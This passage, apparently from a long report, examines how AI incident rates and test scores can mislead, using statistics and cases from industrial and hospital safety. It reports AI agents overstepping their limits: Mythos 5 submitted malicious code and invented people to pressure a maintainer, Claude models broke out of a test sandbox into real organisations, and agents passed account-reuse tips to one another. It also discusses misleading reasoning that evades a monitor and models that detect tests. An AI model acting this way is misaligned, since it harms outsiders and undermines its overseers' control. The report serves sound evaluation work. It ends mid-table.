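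After one clean year, the chance of another clean year is therefore only 50%. To be 99.9% sure of a clean year, the engineer would need 999 clean years. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as a careful development process or a good record with similar products. They concluded that such evidence lets an engineer demonstrate a higher level of safety, but still not the level that the most critical systems require. This is also a problem for supporters of judgement-based auditing, because an expert who claims to know that a failure rate is below one in a billion needs evidence for that claim.

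#### 275 million miles

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report on driverless cars (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. By the rule of three, the distance is 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million, or about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

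That is the minimum, since it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars are really 20% safer than human drivers, a company would have to drive them 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they are safer at all. If they are 5% safer, it would have to drive them 215 billion miles. Measuring more common events takes much less driving. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

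Ten years later, Waymo's cars have driven almost 275 million miles, but with many versions of the software.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised the RAND estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The criticism is right about very safe cars. For a fleet 80% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives a required distance of about 177 million miles, which can't be correct, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. The 275 million figure doesn't depend on the normal distribution, and the 11 billion figure involves about 100 deaths, enough for the approximation to work well.

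One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raised a different objection. The contributor argued that nobody would put a car on the road knowing only how many miles it had driven, and so preferred to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already have.

Suppose that before release, a reviewer is 90% sure that the coding agent leaks a password only once in a billion sessions, but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw would cause a leak once in 10 million. After 30 million sessions without a leak, the reviewer should lower the probability of the flaw to 0.6%. If the flaw would instead cause a leak only once in 100 million sessions, the same record lowers its probability to about 8%. When a flaw would cause harm so rarely that the record would probably be clean anyway, the reviewer ends up with roughly the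 opinion they started with, so the quality of that opinion matters more than the length of the record.

### Nine of 43 test runs

An auditor can learn a lot about common failures from a small number of tests. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge that required them to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the 10, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

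Mythos 5 showed the behaviour in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate an interval for a proportion, gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That is wide, but even the low end is alarming. If the true rate was 21%, AISI had a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once within 13 runs. The five models with no such incidents had only 44 runs between them. That isn't very reassuring, because even taken together those runs rule out only a rate above about 7%.

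The interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages for others working on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

The result is also weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use, and multiplying 21% by a company's yearly sessions would give a meaningless number. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs an error in the instructions led the agent to treat going beyond the intended task as the only way to succeed. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

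The auditor also cannot assume that the rate in ordinary use is close to zero. The nine runs show that Mythos 5 sometimes attacks outsiders, and the later simulations suggest that the incident was not a fluke. When Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack in those simulations, it usually cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account. Järviniemi and colleagues think it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

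A company could look for much rarer failures by running simulated sessions in bulk. At an assumed 10 cents each, 30 million sessions would cost $3 million. But the results would apply to real use only if the simulations resembled it and the model behaved the same way in both. More capable models are often better at detecting simulations, which could change how they behave.

### Do small accidents predict disasters?

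If disasters are too rare to count, an auditor could count smaller accidents and infer the risk of a large one. Safety managers have long justified this with a triangle from Herbert Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident causing a major injury there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many managers concluded that if they reduced the small accidents at the bottom of the triangle, the serious ones at the top would fall in proportion.

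Nobody has been able to check Heinrich's figures, because the insurance records behind them have not survived. Heinrich also described accidents of the same kind, whereas many of his followers add together unrelated accidents. A worker who keeps slipping on an oily floor may eventually break a hip, but a manager cannot learn anything about the pressure in a gas pipe by counting slips.

The ratio also varies between systems and over time. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for each one with a serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars have about 60. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by 44% between 2003 and 2019, from 5.0 to 2.8 per 100 full-time workers. The rate of deaths at work fell by only about an eighth, from 4.0 to 3.5 per 100,000. Some of that gap may reflect employers recording fewer minor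 injuries.

#### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for about three hours without draining any out. The tower overfilled, liquid erupted from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded. Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. All of the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers close to the unit. Some had just come back from a lunch celebrating a month in which no one had missed a day's work because of an injury.

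The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found that the refinery's injury rate in 2004 had been the lowest in its history. Three workers had nevertheless died in major accidents there that same year. The usual American measure, the total recordable incident rate, counts any injury that needs more than first aid:

rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 represents a year's work by 100 people. In this formula, a death counts the same as a cut that needs stitches.

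BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine safety at its five American refineries. The Baker Panel's report (2007) concluded that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of "process safety", meaning control over the danger of fires, explosions and toxic releases. The gloves, handrails and careful driving that prevent most everyday injuries at a refinery don't stop a tower from overfilling.

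#### Deepwater Horizon

Five years later, something similar happened on Deepwater Horizon, a rig that Transocean owned and BP had hired to drill a well in the Gulf of Mexico. By April 2010 the rig had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day's work. On 20 April, managers from both companies were on board, partly to congratulate the crew on this record. That day the crew tested whether the well was sealed and misread a result that showed it was not. Hours later, gas surged up the well and exploded, killing 11 workers.

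In its 2011 report to shareholders on executives' pay, Transocean described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its overall incident rates. The company's worst disaster had happened that year, and the report acknowledged the deaths. Overall incident rates therefore don't measure the risk of disaster.

Two disasters at companies with good injury records don't prove that injury rates are useless for predicting disasters, because investigators don't study the companies with equally good records that had no disaster. A fair test needs data on many companies, with and without disasters.

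#### Testing the injury rate

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) is a study by researchers from a construction safety alliance based at the University of Colorado. It uses 17 years of injury data, covering more than 3 trillion hours of work, to examine how much of the change in companies' injury rates was more than chance and whether the rates were related to deaths.

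A study of companies' injury rates found that 96% to 98% of the variation was random. The researchers found no evidence that companies with low injury rates were less likely to have deaths. A company would need at least 100 months of data before its past rate became reasonably useful for predicting its future rate. Few AI models stay on sale for even 25 months.

The randomness is easy to see in a small firm. If 200 employees work 400,000 hours in a year and suffer 4 recordable injuries, the rate is 2.0. The exact Poisson 95% interval runs from 0.5 to 5.1, so a client who prefers this firm to a competitor with a rate of 3.0 is choosing mostly by luck.

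Hallowell and colleagues tested only one measure, so small events may still sometimes predict large ones, but their result means that an AI auditor can't assume they do. A drop in rude replies or wrongly deleted files is worth having, but the auditor may learn nothing from it about whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

### Choosing better warning signs

The Baker Panel recommended that BP track a set of leading and lagging indicators specific to process safety. Texas City had plenty of relevant events to count. The Chemical Safety Board found eight earlier serious releases from the same vent stack between 1994 and 2004, and the tower had often held too much liquid during previous start-ups. Few of these events injured anyone, so they hardly affected the injury rate. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard that sorts such events into tiers, from large leaks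 down to demands on safety systems and lapses in maintenance.

Some evidence links leading indicators to later safety, but it is weaker than supporters of these indicators often suggest. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations*, used a survey of 2,876 workers at 63 nuclear sites. Sites where staff gave more positive answers about safety culture tended to perform better on several measures in the same period. The links with performance in the following year, which are the ones that matter for a leading indicator, were less consistent.

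Injuries may also affect the indicators used to predict them. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined earlier studies and found that injuries predicted workers' later views of safety better than those views predicted later injuries. In *Leading or Lagging?* (2017), Lingard, Hallowell and colleagues followed a large construction project for five years. Injuries sometimes fell after safety activities such as team briefings, but managers also increased these activities after injuries had risen. An auditor who looked only at the number of briefings in one month could not tell whether the site was becoming safer or managers were responding to a rise in injuries.

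These studies mostly test leading indicators against fairly common events. Disasters are too rare to test the indicators against them properly. The case for counting overfilled towers therefore rests mainly on an engineering understanding of how an overfilled tower can lead to an explosion.

When the steps that lead to disaster are that well understood, an auditor can combine a count with a separate test of the last safeguard. Suppose that in one year the coding agent tries 20 times to delete a customer's whole database, and a permission check stops it every time. Those 20 successes are weak evidence because, by the rule of three, the check might still fail up to about 15% of the time, which would mean three lost databases a year. But the makers can also plant 3,000 test attempts. If the check stops them all, its failure rate is probably below 0.1%, and the expected loss is at most about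 one database in 50 years.

The NRC has done something similar since 1979. It estimates how likely each serious reactor event was to lead to core damage, given the safeguards that remained. For the conditions at Davis-Besse, it estimated a probability of about 6 in 1,000, in a year when the plant's indicators were green.

This method gives much stronger results than waiting for disasters, but it depends on assumptions that the auditor can't check by counting. The planted attempts have to resemble the real ones, and the check must not fail for the same reason that the agent misbehaves. The auditor also has to know which route to disaster to test. This is easy for lost databases, but researchers still disagree about the steps an AI system would take to deliberately evade human control, so an auditor has to judge which small events are worth counting.

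## Comparing incident rates between companies and over time

Customers and regulators will want to use incident counts to compare companies, or to see whether one company is improving. Suppose a rival's coding agent wrongly deletes files in 3.0 sessions per million, against 1.5 for the agent in the earlier example. The rate could be double even if the rival's agent is no more dangerous. The rival's auditor may include deletions that a backup reversed, or may search every log while the other auditor waits for customers to complain. The rival may leave automatic start-up checks out of its session count, which raises its rate. Or its customers may give the agent riskier jobs, such as clearing out old servers.

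The incident rates of two companies, or of one company in two different years, are comparable only if four things match: the definition of an incident, the effort spent looking for incidents, the exposure, and the hazard of the use.

### Three official definitions

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

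- Someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property, through a model's help with weapons, its unsupervised crimes or its escape from control.
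- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last kind requires no harm. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, late amendments changed the clauses on model weights and loss of control to require death or bodily injury.

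The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper, a law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The clause on rights is especially hard to apply. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that somebody would first have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in a developer's data.

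The OECD's definition sets the lowest threshold for harm. The full version in *Name it to tame it* has no minimum severity and includes violations of labour and intellectual property rights. It classifies events that could cause harm but have not done so as hazards rather than incidents.

The table applies a plain reading of the three definitions to four invented events.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | OECD |
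|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent permanently deletes a customer's family photographs | No | Probably not | Incident |
| An error by an AI medical device contributes to one patient's death | No | Serious incident | Incident |
| In ordinary use, an advanced model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but nobody is harmed | Critical safety incident | No | Hazard |
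| Thieves copy an advanced model's weights, and nobody has been hurt so far | No | Probably not | Hazard |

The three definitions would therefore not give the same count. A Californian official and an EU official would each record one incident, but for different events. An analyst using the OECD's terms would record two incidents and two hazards.

Official totals would differ even more, because the two laws apply to different systems. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* covers "high-risk" systems, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate duty for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Article 73 also makes exceptions where other EU rules apply. For example, it requires the maker of an AI medical device to report only infringements of fundamental rights, so the patient's death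 in the table would fit the definition of a serious incident but would not appear in the article's count.

The OECD (2025) has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, and the European Commission says the EU is trying to align its approach with it. But countries may adapt the framework to their own laws, so two governments could collect the same details about each incident and still disagree about which events to report. California will publish a yearly summary of incidents from 2027, but the figures will be anonymised and aggregated, so outsiders won't be able to calculate any company's incident rate from them.

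### What makes one incident

Even people who agree on the definition of an incident can count different numbers of incidents in the same events. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue to which anyone can submit reports, has three entries for the break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, which happened in six test runs. It has one entry for ten AISI test runs in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action. Another entry covers the exposure of more than 100,000 chatbot conversations. So dividing a company's entries by its number of users would not produce a meaningful rate.

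The number of entries also depends on who submits them. Wei and Heim found that most of the database's top contributors come from civil society and the main independent databases have little support from industry or government. The OECD's monitor collects incidents from news reports. A famous company, or one that publishes its mistakes, will probably have more entries than an obscure company whose products do the same harm.

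Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give the example of psychological harm from long use of chatbots. They cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania. They also cite a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, which found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000. These figures cannot show which chatbot does more harm, because the first is a share of weekly users, the second is a share of conversations, and they describe different problems.

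SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "single incident" and has no rule for adding up small harms. EU financial regulation, by contrast, requires banks to combine related computer failures that share a root cause. For ongoing conditions, Gomez and colleagues suggest that companies agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and raise an alarm when a rate moves abnormally far from its usual level. They accept that nobody yet has enough data to say what the usual level is.

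Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that each developer write a safety case about national security and report any event that weakens a claim in it. A regulator would then learn quickly when a developer's argument was failing, but incident counts would be harder to compare, because a developer that made 200 precise claims would have far more to report than one that made five vague ones.

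### Anthropic's search for break-ins

In 2026 Anthropic showed how much an incident count can depend on the effort spent looking for incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet.

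By the next day, staff had identified three incidents. Each occurred during a test in which Claude was asked to find hidden data on a simulated network and told that it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and Claude broke into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April. Before publishing, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

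Anthropic had relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. The set included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included training sessions, many tests unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents, which are helpers that a main agent starts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

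#### Four divided by 481 million

A low incident rate does not necessarily mean that a model is safe, because the rate depends on which transcripts are counted. The first search found three incidents in 141,006 transcripts, or one in 47,000. The later total of four in 481 million is one in 120 million, which is more than 2,500 times lower. Claude's behaviour had not changed in the meantime. The rate fell because Anthropic had added hundreds of millions of transcripts, in most of which a break-in was impossible or very unlikely.

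A useful rate would need the number of runs in which this kind of incident could happen, meaning hacking tests where the model was told it had no internet connection but had an open one. The four incidents involved seven runs, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of them. Claude therefore broke in during 7% of such tests if there were 100 of them, or 0.007% if there were 100,000. The 141,006 runs are closer to the right denominator than the 481 million transcripts, but they leave out the set that the first search missed.

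The rate would also mix an early version of one model, two finished models and an internal research model. It would omit milder misbehaviour, since Anthropic reported only that it had found nothing else as severe.

The wider search may also have missed some incidents. It found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. The result can also depend heavily on what a reviewer sees. In the Mythos 5 incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's misleading reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

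Despite these gaps, Anthropic's search was valuable. Without it, the company would have reported no incidents of this kind, like any other company that had not looked. A regulator who ranked developers by how few break-ins they disclosed would rank those that never searched highest.

### When more reports mean better reporting

Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all use of AI agents inside the company, so its future incident counts will reflect broader monitoring than its past ones. Suppose a company has 20 incidents one year and detects 40% of them, then has 15 the next year and detects 80%. Its recorded total rises from 8 to 12, although the actual number fell by a quarter.

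In 1976, for example, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report near misses in confidence and without fear of punishment. In Issues in Science and Technology, Bauranov describes how the system grew into one of the industry's most important sources of data, over decades in which flying became far safer. An auditor who read the rise in reports as a rise in danger would have been badly wrong. The reports did not necessarily make flying safer, because airlines also improved their aircraft and training.

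The number of reports also depends on who can file them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute, and air traffic staff provide 7% of the total. If the agency stopped accepting their reports, its count would fall by 7% even if the number of collisions stayed the same. Similarly, in one emergency department, staff reports revealed the most new incidents, but patients, families and the hospital's risk managers helped to identify others.

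An auditor can partly correct for this by planting known incidents in the logs and measuring how many the company finds. In the invented example, dividing 8 by 40% gives 20 and dividing 12 by 80% gives 15, which restores the true trend. But the planted incidents need to be about as hard to find as the real ones. An auditor could instead compare only the most serious harms, which are harder to overlook, though companies can record even these inaccurately. Cruise's report of a 2023 crash, for example, left out that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian.

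### Choosing the unit of exposure

AI companies can measure use in sessions, users, messages, actions or hours, and the choice of unit can change which product looks safer. One of the runs in which Claude broke into a real system might involve 34 hours of work, while a chatbot session might last ten seconds.

Suppose one coding agent has 2 incidents per million sessions and another has 6. The first agent's sessions last five minutes on average, and the second's last an hour. The first agent looks three times safer per session, but it has 24 incidents per million hours of work, while the second has 6. For wrongly deleted files, the number of commands that could delete something would probably be a better unit than sessions or hours. For harm that builds up in one person over months, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, an auditor would need to follow individual users.

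### Adjusting for hazardous use

Even if two companies use the same definitions, search equally hard for incidents and count sessions in the same way, one can have a higher incident rate because its customers do more dangerous things. Correcting for this is called risk adjustment. In the following example, sessions are either low-hazard, such as fixing a website's layout, or high-hazard, such as changing a live database.

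| | Incidents per million low-hazard sessions | Incidents per million high-hazard sessions | Share of sessions that are high-hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 20 | 10% |
| System B | 0.8 | 16 | 50% |

The crude rate is each system's overall number of incidents per million sessions:

A: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.9

B: (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 16) = 8.4

System B looks almost three times as dangerous, yet it is 20% safer in both kinds of session. Its crude rate is high because half its sessions are high-hazard. To compare the systems fairly, the auditor can work out what their rates would be on the same mix of sessions. On an equal mix, the result for A is

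A: (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 20) = 10.5

and B stays at 8.4, so the order reverses. Statisticians call this method direct standardisation. The choice of mix changes the numbers but not the order here, since B is better at both kinds of work. If both systems had A's mix, A's rate would be 2.9 and B's about 2.3.

The choice of mix matters more when each system is safer in a different type of session. Suppose a third system, C, has 0.5 incidents per million low-hazard sessions and 24 per million high-hazard ones. C is slightly safer than A on A's mix, with 2.85 incidents per million sessions against 2.9, but less safe on an equal mix, with 12.25 against 10.5. A single adjusted rate would hide this, so the auditor should publish the separate rates and let customers apply the mix that matches their own work.

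Risk adjustment also depends on consistent labels. Suppose system A had 100 million sessions: 90 million low-hazard ones with 90 incidents, and 10 million high-hazard ones with 200. Its makers then broaden the definition of "high-hazard", which moves 10 million low-hazard sessions, with 10 incidents, into the high-hazard group. That group now has 210 incidents in 20 million sessions, or 10.5 per million instead of 20. If the two groups are weighted equally, A's adjusted rate drops from 10.5 to 5.75 per million, and A appears safer than B even though no session has become safer. This can happen even if the makers had an honest reason for the change.

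### Hospital death rates

Hospitals have far more experience with risk adjustment than AI companies do. They can adjust death rates for age, other illnesses and the severity of a patient's condition, as *Measuring Hospital Performance Using Mortality Rates* explains. Many countries use a standardised mortality ratio:

ratio = actual deaths ÷ expected deaths × 100

A statistical model uses the patients' characteristics to estimate the expected number of deaths. A hospital with a ratio of 120 had 20% more deaths than the model predicted.

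*Variability in the measurement of hospital-wide mortality rates* (Shahian, Wolf and colleagues, 2010) tested how much the choice of model matters. Massachusetts gave four vendors the same records of 2,528,624 hospital discharges, and each vendor applied its own method. One vendor included 28% of the discharges, while another included 95%. Two vendors selected sicker patients, so the death rates in their samples were 4.0% and 5.9%, compared with a state average of 2.1%. The correlation between any two methods' estimates of each patient's risk of dying was between 0.46 and 0.70.

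The vendors sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same hospital. In 2006, 28 hospitals had more deaths than expected according to one method, and 12 of those had fewer than expected according to at least one other. The vendors all had the same records, so the differences could not have come from the data. Shahian and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: there was no national standard for which patients to include, the vendors used different statistics, or a hospital's overall death rate may not reflect the quality of its care.

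#### The argument over Mid Staffordshire

*Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance* (Lilford and Pronovost, 2010) argues for the last of these explanations. Earlier research had found that 0.25% of hospital admissions ended in a preventable death. If about 5% of patients die in hospital, only one death in 20 is preventable, and a hospital with twice the usual number of preventable deaths would have only about 5% more deaths in total. Yet standardised mortality ratios varied by about 60% between British hospitals, so most of the variation must have come from something other than preventable deaths.

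They also explain how adjustment can make a comparison worse. Suppose diabetes raises a patient's risk of dying by four percentage points in Glasgow, where patients arrive with more advanced disease, and by two points in the wealthier suburb of Four Oaks. A model that uses the average of three points will predict ten deaths too few for every 1,000 diabetic patients in Glasgow and ten too many in Four Oaks, so the Glasgow hospital will look worse than it is and the Four Oaks hospital better. (The place names are from Lilford and Pronovost, and the figures are invented.) An AI auditor could make the same mistake by treating "database work" as equally hazardous everywhere, when one company's customers keep backups and another's do not.

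Lilford and Pronovost were responding to events at Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust, where a high death rate had prompted the regulator, the Healthcare Commission, to investigate. A later inquiry heard many complaints about poor care. Lilford and Pronovost argued that other hospitals might have looked just as bad if investigated as thoroughly, and that an investigation is itself a punishment. They did not claim that the trust was blameless. Black's editorial *Assessing the quality of hospitals*, in the medical journal BMJ, also criticised the ratio as neither valid nor reliable enough for its purpose.

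The ratio's defenders replied that it had worked. Jarman, Aylin and Bottle (2010), in *A plea for reason*, wrote that poor care at Mid Staffordshire would probably have continued without the mortality alerts. The regulator's main system had not revealed the poor care. Under that system, hospitals assessed their own compliance with mostly process-based standards. When the regulator checked hospitals it considered at risk, it found that they had wrongly assessed two thirds of the standards it examined. Jarman and colleagues, whose research unit was funded by the health information organisation Dr Foster Intelligence, wanted regulators to use both death rates and information about how hospitals treat patients.

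In *Strengths and weaknesses of hospital standardised mortality ratios*, Bottle, Jarman and Aylin later found that differences in how much detail hospitals record about patients' other illnesses usually affected the ratio in a given year less than critics suspected. They added that the difference between a score of 118 and one of 122 does not matter to a regulator who uses the ratio only to decide which hospitals to look at more closely.

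The defenders have a good case for using death rates as an alarm, but a much weaker one for using them to rank hospitals. Mid Staffordshire shows that an alert can reveal a real problem, but we can't infer from one success how often alerts are false or how many bad hospitals never set one off. Lilford and Pronovost recommended that auditors directly measure whether staff follow safe practice, such as giving patients drugs to prevent blood clots before a hip replacement, so the failure of self-assessment is a poor argument against their proposal.

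Expert review of individual deaths does not easily solve the problem either. In 2015 the British government planned to have reviewers judge whether 2,000 deaths a year in English hospitals had been avoidable, and to rank hospitals on the results. *Ranking hospitals on avoidable death rates derived from retrospective case record review* (Abel and Lyratzopoulos, 2015) concluded that the plan was unsuitable for classifying hospitals, partly because it is hard to tell whether a death was avoidable. If one death in 20 is avoidable, the reviewers would find only about 100 avoidable deaths a year, too few to compare individual hospitals.

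#### Narrower comparisons

Critics of hospital-wide death rates still consider some outcomes useful. Lilford and Pronovost suggest measuring deaths after heart surgery, which depend heavily on the surgeon's skill, and infections that patients catch in hospital. Shahian, Iezzoni and Meyer (2012) recommend comparing deaths only for conditions and procedures where the link to quality is clear, few patients have to be excluded, and the numbers are large enough.

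AI auditors could follow the same advice by comparing how often two coding agents wrongly delete files during one common job, such as updating a customer's database, using the same definition and the same log search for both. A single rate for all incidents per million sessions, covering everything from homework help to live databases, would have most of the faults of a hospital-wide death rate. It would also lack anything like the standard patient records that the four vendors in Massachusetts had in common.

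## Comparing test results between models and settings

An auditor who can't get comparable records of real use can give every model the same test instead. For example, the auditor could give two coding agents the same 1,000 tasks on a simulated customer's computer and count how often each deletes a file it should have kept. The auditor controls the number of tasks and how hazardous they are, which solves two of the problems with comparing incident rates. Testing also reveals failures that are rare in use or hidden in private logs. But the same model can get very different scores depending on how the testers run it and who grades the results.

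### Instructions and token budgets

Test results depend partly on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can or will do. The wording of the prompt alone can change which of two models looks better. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) gave three models hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. With ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 51.0% correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro 50.0%. They then told the models to plan a derivation first, label any guesses, and say so if they could not solve the problem rigorously. Claude's score fell to 34.8% and Gemini's to 46.7%, so Claude's lead of 1 percentage point became a lead of about 12 points for Gemini. Much of this gap arose because Claude declined to answer 23.5% of the problems under the strict instructions, compared with 10.4% for Gemini.

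Testers also limit how long an agent may work, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI measured how much this limit matters for hacking tasks. It estimated each model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. For the most capable models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. One simulated attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

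A small token budget can also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons doubled every five months at the smaller budget, they would double about every three months at the larger one. Larger budgets didn't help on HealthBench, a healthcare test, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written.

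ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that AISI has kept the limit of 2.5 million tokens in some of its tests so that it can compare new results with old ones. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. Even with it, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks. A fixed limit is therefore useful for comparing models, but a low score under a small limit is poor evidence that a model is harmless, since a criminal could pay for more tokens.

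### What the joint tests found

Government institutes in several countries have studied these effects together. In November 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported a pilot test of one model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third and latest round by the network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). This round tested AI agents and involved eight countries and the European Commission.

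One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore's institute gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were requests for help with a crime, and others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's data to a stranger. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Only the larger model did better in English than in most other languages.

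These differences between languages are hard to interpret. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the software tool the agent needed, so the tool failed. The institutes also ran each model only once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

For the other half, the UK and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two different models on two sets of hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect. One model, which the report calls Model E, solved about 68% of the puzzles in the InterCode set and about 10% in the harder Cybench set. Rewording the prompt had no significant effect. Removing one of the agents' tools lowered their scores only slightly, because they found workarounds, such as running Python programs through the remaining command-line tool,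 but they used many more tokens.

Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the two models differently. Model E's average score on InterCode fell by 39% from the lowest temperature to the highest. Model F's score changed less, perhaps because the testers had also limited its randomness in other ways. Two auditors who tested the same pair of models at different temperatures could therefore disagree about the size of the gap between the models' scores.

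Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. The model often repeated the same action or plan instead of trying something new. AISI's later tests found large gains from bigger budgets, especially for newer models, so testers can't assume that a budget large enough for one model will be enough for its successor.

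Some failures were the testers' fault. One puzzle told agents to open a file called "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The researchers searched the InterCode logs for error messages and found signs of technical faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A better agent might have worked around some of these faults, but the faults still make the gap between the two models harder to interpret.

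The exercise did not test whether institutes working separately would reach the same verdict on a model. Singapore ran the main fraud and leakage tests for everyone, and the institutes in the hacking half of the exercise varied the settings on purpose. To check for agreement, two institutes would have to test the same model without consulting each other and then compare results.

### Changing the grader

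Ren and colleagues wanted to know how often models reach a correct answer by an invalid shortcut, such as guessing a formula and checking it against a few cases. They had three models grade the same 300 solutions.

| Who had to flag a solution | Share of solutions flagged |
|---|---|
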